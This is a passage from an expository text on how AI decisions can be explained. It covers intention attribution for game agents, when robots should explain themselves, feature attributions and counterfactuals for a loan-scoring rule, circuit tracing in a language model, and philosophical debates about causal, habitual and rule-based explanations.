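An invented example shows what the threshold does. A cook plays rounds of five steps and starts each round holding an empty dish. Half the time it fills the dish with soup, and otherwise it puts the dish down. After filling the dish, it carries the soup to the counter 80% of the time, and at the counter it hands the soup over 90% of the time. If it fails at any point, it delivers nothing that round. The intention to deliver is 0.9 at the counter, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 just after the cook fills the dish, and 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 at the start. The cook spends 8%, 10% and 20% of its time in these three situations, respectively.

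| Threshold C | Situations with an attributed intention | Share of time covered | Chance that the cook delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | At the counter | 8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | At the counter, or dish just filled | 18% | 80% |
| 0.3 | All three | 38% | 57% |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define interpretability as the share of time for which the observer has any answer to "why?". They define reliability as the probability that the attributed intention is fulfilled, averaged over the situations covered. Lowering the threshold increases interpretability but reduces reliability. Adding more hypothesised desires can also increase interpretability.

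In the experiments, the graph for each agent came from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. With a threshold of 0.5, the method did very well for one cook in a kitchen where the two cooks had to pass ingredients over a counter. It attributed an intention 77% of the time, and the cook fulfilled the intention 91% of the time. For the cooks that specialised in delivering soup in a small kitchen with one pot, the attributed intentions were also reliable, but the method attributed them only about 15% of the time. These cooks were apparently idle for most of the remaining time.

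The graph can answer several questions. Asked what the agent intends, it lists every desire whose probability reaches the threshold. Asked how the agent will fulfil one, it traces the most promising path. A cook standing by a finished pot with a dish had a 0.82 intention to deliver soup, and the path was to fill the dish, go right, go down and hand the soup over. Asked why the agent took an action, the method calculates how much the action should raise the probability of fulfilling the desire:

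expected gain = (the sum, over possible next situations s′, of P(s′ | action, s) × I_d(s′)) − I_d(s)

If the gain is positive, the action furthers the desire. If it isn't, the action might still have been a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, and the method reports the chance that it would succeed. If neither explanation works, the method treats the action as unintentional with respect to the hypothesised desires.

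A question about why the agent took one action rather than another, the foil, is harder to answer. The observer can compare the two only if the agent took the foil often enough in the same situation for its consequences to show up in the data. In many cases the agent never did, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think answering the question would then require a causal model of the agent and its surroundings.

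The gaps in coverage can be informative. In one game, no intention could be attributed to a cook for about 80 steps. When the researchers investigated, they found that it was stuck waiting for a plate that its partner wasn't passing. The same check can also show that an agent lacks an expected desire. In a kitchen that kept the cooks apart, one of them never delivered soup when it had the chance, though delivering soup is the point of the game.

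Still, an intention in this sense is only a forecast, and a forecast can be accurate even if the agent isn't aiming at anything. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tested a cook that chose its moves at random. In the few situations where the method attributed an intention to it, the intention usually came true because the cook was bound to take the right action by chance. In the small kitchen, the cook spent less than 0.1% of its time in these situations, so its randomness was clear from the low coverage. Side effects are a more serious problem. If a cook always blocked its partner on the way to the counter, and an observer proposed that it wanted to do so, the measurements would support the proposal even if the blocking was only a side effect. The method would also fail to attribute an intention to an agent that kept trying and failing to reach a goal.

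### When to explain at all

A system that explained everything it did would soon annoy people. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked when people want an explanation and what it should contain. They showed 33 volunteers from several academic institutions a picture of a kitchen and written scenarios about a robot working there. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens the door.

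Each participant responded to at least three of six scenarios. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For someone with an even chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise the chance to about 77%.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so it won't explain the same sequence again. The lists can start empty, in which case the robot explains every new sequence once, or they can start with familiar pairs such as opening a door and walking through it. Each user can have separate lists, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows why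 the robot is heading for the kitchen and other people may not.

To decide what to say, the robot collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and any larger plans that contain it. It then looks ahead for the first step that will change one of these conditions. In the dishwasher case, the condition is that the door is closed and the step is to open it. The robot could say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it first."

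Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms in a simulated household but didn't test them on users. The list of expected actions is a crude model of surprise because it depends only on the previous action. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher before the table, it will stay silent the next time, even if the door is already open and the detour makes no sense. For the booking assistant, a better rule might be to compare each booking with the consultant's usual one and explain only the exceptions.

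### Common failures

Participants in the kitchen study also rated six explanations of each surprising action on a scale from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| All of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| All of its current intentions | 3.34 |
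| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| A single action | 1.53 |

Citing the overall goal did almost as badly as naming an action, probably because participants already knew the goal. The user had asked for the cups to go into the dishwasher, so saying that the robot's goal was to load the dishwasher told participants nothing new. A more specific goal, such as opening the door, can still tell them something new. The builder of a BDI agent can avoid the problem by designing it never to cite a goal that the user assigned.

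Listing every factor is a milder failure in this table but can do more harm elsewhere. In one of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone flies to a depot to collect supplies. The full explanation has seven parts, including that the drone's battery isn't low and that it has received no new requests. The contrastive explanation has two: the drone isn't holding the supplies and it isn't at the depot. In two of his six scenarios, full explanations left people less confident that the system had acted correctly than no explanation did. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko) found evidence that single-factor explanations, on the other hand, are too short. The system in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) doesn't fix the length in advance. The user and the agent take turns revealing what they think happened until they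 find where their accounts differ, which can take many turns if the difference lies far back.

Filtering is risky because an explanation that answers the wrong foil leaves out what the listener needed. Winikoff's pancake robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil here was tossing the pancake in the air. Someone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment needed to hear that the first side was done, which the filter had removed. Winikoff suspects that this is why people preferred the full explanation in this case.

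An explanation is most misleading when it cites a goal that the system isn't pursuing. With a policy graph, this can happen whenever an observer proposes a plausible desire and the agent's behaviour happens to fit. It can also happen when a system stores its goals, because someone still has to put them into words. In two of Winikoff's drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanations cite a task of guiding a responder. Winikoff worded these explanations by hand from the software's output.

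We can test a goal explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the goal would require. If the assistant books early trains because it wants the consultant to be on time, it should switch to the 8:00 once that train becomes punctual. If it keeps booking the 7:10, it is probably following something else, such as her past bookings or a fixed rule.

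## Building explanations from physical and computational causes

Some software has no goal that would help explain its decisions. A lender's program, for example, may compute a score from an application form and compare it with a threshold. An applicant who asks why the lender refused him learns little from hearing that the program is designed to predict repayment. He needs to hear about the computation, which can be described in several ways.

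Take an invented rule with only two inputs:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 20 points. An applicant gets 20 points for his income of 40,000 a year and loses 6 for three missed payments, so he scores 14 and the lender turns him down. This rule is short enough that the lender could explain the decision by printing it. A real credit model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow, so researchers have devised methods for explaining its outputs. Many of these methods only require running the model on different inputs.

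### Dividing up the score

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, or "features". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods. Most of these methods compare the actual input x with a reference input x′, called the baseline. The contributions of the features add up to the difference between the two outputs:

sum of the contributions = f(x) − f(x′)

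Here f(x) is the model's output for x. Suppose the baseline is a successful applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed one payment, which gives her a score of 28. The refused applicant scored 14 points lower. His income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10 and his missed payments contribute −2 × (3 − 1) = −4.

The baseline serves as the foil in a question such as "Why did I score 14 when she scored 28?", so changing the baseline changes the answer.

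| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 60,000, missed one payment | 28 | −10 | −4 |
| Earns 44,000, missed one payment | 20 | −2 | −4 |
| Earns nothing, missed no payments | 0 | +20 | −6 |

All three rows are correct. Compared with someone who only just qualified, the applicant lost twice as many points through missed payments as through income. The last row uses zeros as the baseline, as many programs do, and there his income counts heavily in his favour. He can't interpret the figures unless the lender also tells him the baseline.

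Dividing up the score is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the lender takes another 6 points off anyone who earns less than 50,000 and has missed more than one payment. The applicant now scores 8, while the woman earning 60,000 still scores 28. If we change her income to his and then her missed payments to his, each step lowers her score by 10 points. If we change the missed payments first, that step lowers it by 4 points and the income step by 16. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's effect over all the orders, so income contributes −13 and missed payments −7. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the widely used method SHAP on this idea and proves that only one attribution in a certain class has a particular set of desirable properties.

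Someone also has to decide what it means to leave an input out. Suppose the form asks for a postcode, which the rule ignores. If we swap the applicant's postcode for another, his score stays the same, so the postcode contributes nothing. But we could instead ask what score we would expect if we knew only his postcode. If people in that district earn little, the expected score is low, and this method attributes part of a low score to the postcode. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Swapping can also create applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and a model's output for such a person may be a poor guide to its output for real ones.

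Choices like these help explain why attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and they want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the baseline and other choices behind it.

### Finding the smallest change

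A counterfactual explanation leaves the score undivided and describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses because he earns £30,000, and who would have received the loan at £45,000. On their definition, some inputs take new values, all the others stay constant, and the result is different. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones. In general terms, the task is to find

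x* = the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

If there are more than two possible decisions, x′ must lead to the one the person wanted. We can solve for x′ with algebra if the rule is simple, and a program can search for it in a complicated model by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

The applicant in our example needs six more points. An income of 52,000 would bring him to 26 − 6 = 20, and a record with no missed payments would bring him to 20 − 0 = 20. An income of 48,000 with two missed payments would also bring him to 20. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure distance. One missed payment lowers the score by as much as 4,000 of income raises it. The search will return the higher income if the distance measure treats one missed payment as a bigger change than 4,000 of income, and the clean record if it treats the missed payment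 as the smaller change.

The smallest change may also be useless to him. He can look for a better-paid job, but he can't go back and make the payments he missed. Wachter and colleagues therefore think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that the choice should consider which inputs a person can change. Changing one input can also change another. If a new job raises his income but resets his years with the same employer, and the lender counts those years, he may be refused again despite the higher salary. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effects of such changes jointly.

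A counterfactual can correctly describe how the model treats an input even if the model is wrong about the world. If someone trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, and would not have trusted her had she been born in July, her star sign explains their trust even though it is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Attributions also describe the model and not the world. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates claims about one fitted model from claims about a population and from claims about causes in the world, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. The loan rule subtracts points for missed payments, but this doesn't show that missing a payment makes anyone less able to repay.

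The two kinds of explanation can seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Missed payments account for only 4 of the 14 points between the applicant and the woman who scored 28, yet a clean record alone would have got him his loan. The attribution compares him with someone who had missed a payment herself, and it ignores the threshold. With her payment record he would have scored 18, still too low, and with her income he would have scored 24. The attribution answers "Why did I score so much lower than she did?", and the counterfactual answers "What would have got me the loan?" If he wants to apply again, he needs the counterfactual. If he suspects that the lender gives too much weight to one item, the attribution is more useful, because "you would have needed 52,000" doesn't show that missed payments count.

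### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Attributions and counterfactuals relate inputs to outputs without describing the steps in between. The loan rule has few such steps. But a language model computes each word through billions of operations that no programmer designed, and two different computations could produce the same word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computation took place.

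Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers train a substitute for part of the network. Much of the model's processing takes place in units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The substitute has up to 30 million units, also called features, though these are internal parts and not inputs. Training rewards the substitute for reproducing the neurons' combined output with only a few features active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so that one might get the label "Texas".
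2. For the prompt they want to study, they add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the activity of the earlier feature by the strength of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, just as the contributions of income and missed payments add up to a difference in score. The result is a network of contributions called an attribution graph.
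4. They remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.
5. They group related features by hand. They then test the resulting account on the original model by suppressing or activating the features and watching what happens.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence during training.

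In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital. This group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. For the most direct test, they ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas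 prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment therefore supports the two-step route, though it doesn't show how much the memorised link normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method of intervention guarantees some of the internal changes. Other researchers can run similar tests with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package on PyPI that computes attribution graphs and lets users set features to any value.

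### What makes it a scientific explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this research to the idea of a mechanism in the philosophy of science, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce something. An explanation that identifies the parts also shows where to intervene, as the Texas features did.

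Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition. For them, an explanation in this field must meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network itself and not the surrounding software, which may search the web or call other programs.
- It is ontic, meaning that it cites things that really exist in the network and not just convenient fictions.
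- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong.

The Dallas explanation is model-level and clearly falsifiable, since the model could have gone on answering "Austin" after the swap. It meets the other two conditions only in part. The interventions are good evidence that something in the network stands for Texas, but researchers chose the labels and groupings. The explanation also has gaps, because nobody can interpret the corrections, and the graph doesn't explain why the model's attention moved information where it did.

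Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that activity in a network represents Texas. The activity must carry information about Texas, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model err by changing the activity. Activating the California features on a prompt about Dallas tests the third condition.

Their definition excludes an explanation that only gets the outputs right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose the lender's software actually computes (income − 4 × missed payments) ÷ 2. This gives every applicant the same score as the original rule, and our applicant's is (40 − 12) ÷ 2 = 14. An explanation of that score as 20 points for income less 6 for missed payments would be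 behaviourally faithful, but the software never computed a 20 or a 6. That difference matters to an engineer looking for a bug, though the applicant has no reason to care about it.

Circuit tracing is one of several approaches to explaining language models. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the explanations in this research along four axes. The Dallas case can illustrate each axis.

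| Axis | The Dallas circuit | A contrasting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Level of organisation | Features inside the network | The task that the whole model performs |
| Mode of analysis | Tracing parts and intervening on them | Deriving a result from statistical learning theory |
| Time span | The production of one word | The development of the circuit during training |
| Generality | One prompt in one model | Any network trained in a similar way |

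For the first axis, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's three levels to language models. Researchers can ask how a model's function shapes it, what solutions it has learned, or how its weights and units implement those solutions. On the time axis, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls for a mathematical theory of training that would explain how mechanisms develop.

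The 2026 classification looks at research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. Grokking shows why time span matters, because a complete description of the finished network could explain how it solves a new problem but not why the ability arrived so late.

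### Whether these explanations are causal

The philosopher Buijsman thinks that the explanations this section has so far treated as causal are, strictly speaking, not causal. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a trained model is the mathematical function that training fits to data. The model is also software, which Buijsman regards as an abstract specification that many computers can carry out, well or badly. On this view, a function has no causes or effects, unlike a chip that computes it. The number 14 follows from the loan rule and the applicant's figures as 4 follows from 2 + 2, without anything causing it.

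Buijsman still thinks the usual explanations work. The output depends on the input, because a different input could have given a different output, and the function depends on the training data. For example, facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. Adding more varied faces reduced the gap. According to Buijsman, "Because there were too few dark-skinned faces in the data" is a good explanation whether or not we call the dependence causal.

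Explaining without causes is a problem because equations work in both directions. We can calculate from a score of 14 and three missed payments that the applicant earns 40,000, but the score doesn't explain the income. Some philosophers reply that the backward dependence is indefinite, since many different inputs could give the same output. Buijsman answers that counterfactual methods remove this indefiniteness, because once we choose a distance measure, there is generally one closest input that scores 20. His own solution relies on the order in which software computes. Any computer that runs the loan rule must have the income before it can compute the score, so changing the income affects the score, but changing the score afterwards doesn't affect the income.

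Interventions on running systems look like a counterexample. In the Dallas experiment, researchers changed numbers in a working computer, and it then produced a different word. By any ordinary standard, one physical event caused another. Buijsman accepts that this happened in the computer, but he can also describe the experiment as calculating what a slightly altered function would output. Both descriptions predict "Sacramento", so the result doesn't favor either one.

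A hardware fault shows the difference between physical and computational explanations more clearly. Suppose a memory error flips one bit of the applicant's stored income and changes it from 40 to 104. The software computes 52 − 6 = 46, and the lender approves the loan. Only the physical fault can explain the approval, because the rule gives him a score of 14 on his real income. Without the fault, any working computer running the rule would refuse him, so the details of the chip don't help explain the refusal.

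The answer therefore depends on what the question is about. An applicant who asks why the lender refused him on Tuesday is asking about an event, and events have causes, including the figure he wrote on the form. Buijsman seems right about the question of why the model gives 14 for these figures, because that question is about a function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call neural networks mathematical objects, yet they require causal explanations. The two positions are compatible if the causes belong to the computation as it runs. In practice, the distinction is a reason to check that the system in use is running the model that someone has explained.

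Some explanations aren't causal on either reading. Buijsman cites a theorem about fairness. If a disease is more common in women than in men, then, except in special cases, any test that estimates a person's risk must have at least one of three flaws. Its estimates are too high or too low for one sex, or they are higher on average for healthy people of one sex than the other, or they are higher on average for people with the disease of one sex than the other. The theorem can explain to a developer why her test has such a flaw. No intervention on the network would remove the constraint, and the constraint doesn't depend on the order in which the software runs.

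In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, Kasirzadeh (2019) had already argued that explanations should include such facts. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. One can ask which of her characteristics caused the rejection and which merely correlate with it. One can also ask what the algorithm was optimising, what part its training data played and which characteristics it could represent. If the company defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, that definition is part of the reason Nora was rejected, and a list of her characteristics wouldn't reveal it.

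### How causal answers fail

An accurate causal answer can be too long to use, so someone has to shorten it and decide what to leave out. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Much of a graph is also uninteresting. When the model adds two numbers, for instance, many of the active features only indicate that the prompt is about numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) found that explanations still typically cover only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons.

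An answer can also be at the wrong level for the listener. The loan applicant wants to know about the 52,000, and an engineer may need the intermediate values. Williams and colleagues argue that no level is the one true description of a network and that the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to do. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a rough account may be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires a much more precise one. More detail doesn't always lead to a better high-level answer, just as knowing the laws of particle physics doesn't by itself give you the laws of thermodynamics. Sometimes the cause lies outside the network. If a chatbot looked up the capital of Texas on the web, tracing its circuits will show how it copied the word "Austin" but not where the answer came from.

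The most deceptive failure is an explanation that is true only of an approximation of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their substitute for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Without corrections for each prompt, the substitute's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match by construction, but the substitute may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph of the substitute's computation as a hypothesis until they have tested it by intervening on the original model.

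Simpler methods carry the same risk. Many of them fit a straight-line approximation to a complicated model around one person's data. Suppose the lender's real rule ignores any income above 45,000. Around an income of 40,000 it behaves exactly like the rule at the start of this section, so the approximation would be perfect there, and it would imply that 52,000 is enough. But with three missed payments, the applicant could never score more than 22.5 − 6 = 16.5, whatever he earned, so he would still be refused. The approximation is therefore wrong as advice, though whether an approximate account can ever justify a refusal is a separate question. The lender could catch the mistake by entering an income of 52,000 into the real system before writing to him.

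## Answering with habit, precedent, statistics or authority

The lender could tell the refused applicant that it usually refuses people with three missed payments, that most borrowers like him defaulted, or that its lending policy sets a limit. These answers are short and don't describe any computation, so people can give them without knowing how the software works. But as with the punctuality record, the same words may explain a decision or only support it.

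*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) catalogues nine types of explanation for people who design AI systems. An ontology here is a machine-readable vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. Each type of explanation has "sufficiency conditions", which are what a system needs in order to give it. Three of the types cover precedent, statistics and circumstances.

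| Type | What it gives | Question it answers | Sufficiency conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Actual earlier cases that support the conclusion | Where else did the system recommend this? | At least one earlier case resembles this one and had an explanation |
| Statistical | Data on how often something happens under stated conditions | What percentage of people with this condition recovered? | There are figures on how often the outcome in the recommendation occurs |
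| Contextual | Information beyond the explicit inputs, such as facts about the user or the surroundings, that affected the computation | What about the wider situation prompted this? | There are extra inputs outside the description of the situation, and including them gives more insight |

The case-based condition rules out a common evasion, in which a lender tells an applicant, "We refused the last applicant like you." This answer doesn't explain the decision unless the lender can also explain why it refused the last applicant.

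But the conditions mostly concern what material is available. A system could meet those for case-based and statistical explanations with cases and figures it looked up after deciding. Even for contextual explanations, where the definition requires that the information affected the computation, the conditions include no test of whether it did. A designer who wants true explanations should therefore add the condition that the decision would have been different, or at least less likely, without the case or figure.

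Experts use these answers too. Chari and colleagues studied clinicians working with a prototype for diabetes care. More than half the time, the clinicians needed either contextual explanations or "everyday" ones, which appeal to general knowledge. Their everyday explanations were often rules of thumb from their own practice.

### Statistics and precedent

The 8:00 train had long delays on 12 of 40 weekdays. This record can explain why the assistant avoided the train, but not why the train was late on any one of those days.

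A percentage also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose five of the twelve delays fell on the eight Mondays. The train was then late on 63% of Mondays and 22% of other days, or 30% of days overall. If the meeting is on a Thursday, 22% is the better estimate of the risk. But if the assistant relied on the overall figure when it made the booking, a true explanation would cite 30%. Citing 22% would misstate the reason for the booking, even though it would give the consultant better evidence about the risk.

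A system can decide entirely by precedent. Suppose a lender's program finds the five past borrowers most similar to an applicant and refuses the loan if three or more of them defaulted. "Four of the five borrowers most like you defaulted" then describes how the program decided, and the applicant only needs to ask what it counts as similar. Now suppose the lender uses the scoring rule from the previous section instead, and an employee looks up similar borrowers after the refusal. The same sentence is then only evidence that the refusal was prudent. Deleting those borrowers from the records could change the first program's decision but not the second's.

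A neural network trained on past bookings falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't look up earlier travellers when it books a train, but the most accurate short answer may be that people with ten o'clock meetings mostly took the early train and the network learned to do the same. That answer gives causal history in Malle's sense, so it doesn't tell the consultant which details of her trip triggered the booking.

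A common output does not show that a model is repeating a regularity. "Austin" is a very common word after "the capital of Texas is", but in the Dallas experiment, interventions on the network supported the explanation that it reached the answer in two steps. The test for goal explanations also applies here. If a network books the 7:10 even for a noon meeting, it is probably imitating its data. Retraining it on different bookings would be a stronger test.

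### Whether habit explains anything

The answer "It always does that" may just restate how often something happens. It explains the behaviour only if it refers to something that keeps the repetition going. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (Pollard, 2006) describes a habit explanation as one that refers to a pattern of behaviour that a person regularly performs in characteristic circumstances and that repetition has made automatic. For example, people put the kettle on in the morning through force of habit, or miss a turning because they usually drive straight on. People mostly mention habits to point out a quirk or a slip, but Pollard thinks habits could explain a vast number of ordinary actions.

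Philosophers disagree about whether a habit gives the agent a reason or shows that she had none. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, set out the case for the second view before rejecting it. Psychologists usually hold that a cue in the surroundings triggers a habit directly, whatever the person currently wants. For example, a woman who runs every morning at nine may reach for her running shoes the day after injuring her knee, and Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba reportedly marched off in perfect formation when they landed. Davidson thought that people act for a reason only when that reason causes the action. If he was right, habitual behaviour doesn't seem to be done for a reason, and any reasons people give for it later are rationalisations.

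Some philosophers reply that an unconscious goal causes the behaviour. Kalis and Ometto ask how anyone could know that such a goal exists. They also point out that a goal can cause behaviour by accident. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers usually exclude such accidents by requiring the agent to deliberate, which people acting from habit don't do. Kalis and Ometto therefore give up the idea that reasons have to be causes. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they conclude that people do many habitual things for reasons.

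Hornett (2023) argues in *The Force of Habit* that a habit can itself supply a reason. He discusses Helen, who always stays at the same London hotel. She learns that other hotels are cheaper, thinks it over, and goes to her usual one because she has grown fond of it. Hornett doesn't find this case decisive, since one could say that she acts from fondness and not from habit. He uses further cases to argue that people can deliberate and still act from habit. In his view, habits motivate people through a feeling of familiarity, which reveals a reason for doing the usual thing.

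When a booking assistant answers "you always take the 7:10", it is citing the consultant's habit. If the software uses her past bookings because people tend to like familiar trains, her habit is an ordinary reason for the choice, much like Helen's. But the habit may be the software's own, for instance because someone once set the 7:10 as the default. The software has no feeling of familiarity to act on, and this case is closer to that of the runner with the injured knee. "That's the default" is then the truest answer available, and it is useful because the consultant learns from it that the software didn't compare the trains this time.

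### A robot that cites its rules

Some systems do decide by rules, and for them a rule can be a complete answer. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot shopping for its owner, who wants glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, but it could take both without paying. It has two rules: it must not leave the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and it must leave with as many things as possible. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so no number of extra items can justify a theft.

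For each course of action, the robot counts the items for which it would break each rule.

| Course of action | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The robot chooses the course with the fewest thefts and uses the last column only to break ties. (If the rules had equal priority, it would multiply each count by a weight and minimise the total.) Buying one item is as good as buying the other, and the robot buys the glasses.

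The robot first checks the assumption behind a why-question. If asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. If the assumption holds, it checks whether the alternative was possible. If it was, the robot works out what it would have done and compares the rules broken in each case. For example, if asked why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the user asks further, it specifies that the violation would have been theft.

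When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says, with unusual candor, that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. If asked how, it describes buying the watch instead. A person might have made up a preference for the glasses. The rules explain why the robot bought one item and didn't steal the other, but not why it chose the glasses over the watch.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people transcripts containing the robot's explanations, vague replies ("The alternative would have broken more important rules") or clumsy word-for-word translations of the rules from logic. People found the robot's explanations clearer than both alternatives and felt that they understood its decisions better, though the study didn't test whether they did. They also trusted the robot more when it gave these explanations than when it gave the translations. The advantage in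 trust over the vague replies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060).

Chatbots cite rules mostly when they refuse a request. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, but it doesn't have to explain why. A user who hears only "I can't help with that here" knows to try another service but can't challenge the rule. "My instructions don't allow it" is more useful to her, if it is true, because it tells her where the refusal comes from. If the company running the chatbot wrote such an instruction, a developer can test the explanation by deleting the instruction and asking again. If the refusal comes from training, the model may have no written rule in its input when it answers, and "this is against policy" may just be a phrase it learned to use in refusals.

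### When an appeal to authority is sound

"The rule requires it" and "the guideline recommends it" appeal to different kinds of authority. A travel policy makes it compulsory to arrive an hour early simply by requiring it, whereas a drug's effectiveness doesn't depend on whether a medical guideline recommends it.

In an example from Chari and colleagues, a clinician asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. The system answers that drug A isn't sufficient for this patient, who has high blood sugar, and that the guidelines recommend drug B instead. If the system consulted the guidelines, they explain why it recommended drug B, but not why drug B works better. A clinician who wants to know that has to read the studies the guidelines are based on.

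The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, treated an appeal to expert opinion as reasonable but open to challenge through six critical questions. Is the source a credible expert? Is it an expert in the relevant field? What exactly did it assert? Is it trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does evidence support the assertion? The third question may reveal that a guideline covers only adults when the patient is a child, and the fourth that its authors took money from the maker of drug B. The clinician can't check any of this if the system says only "guidelines recommend it". The system should at least name the guideline, its date and the recommendation it applied.

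### Empty reasons

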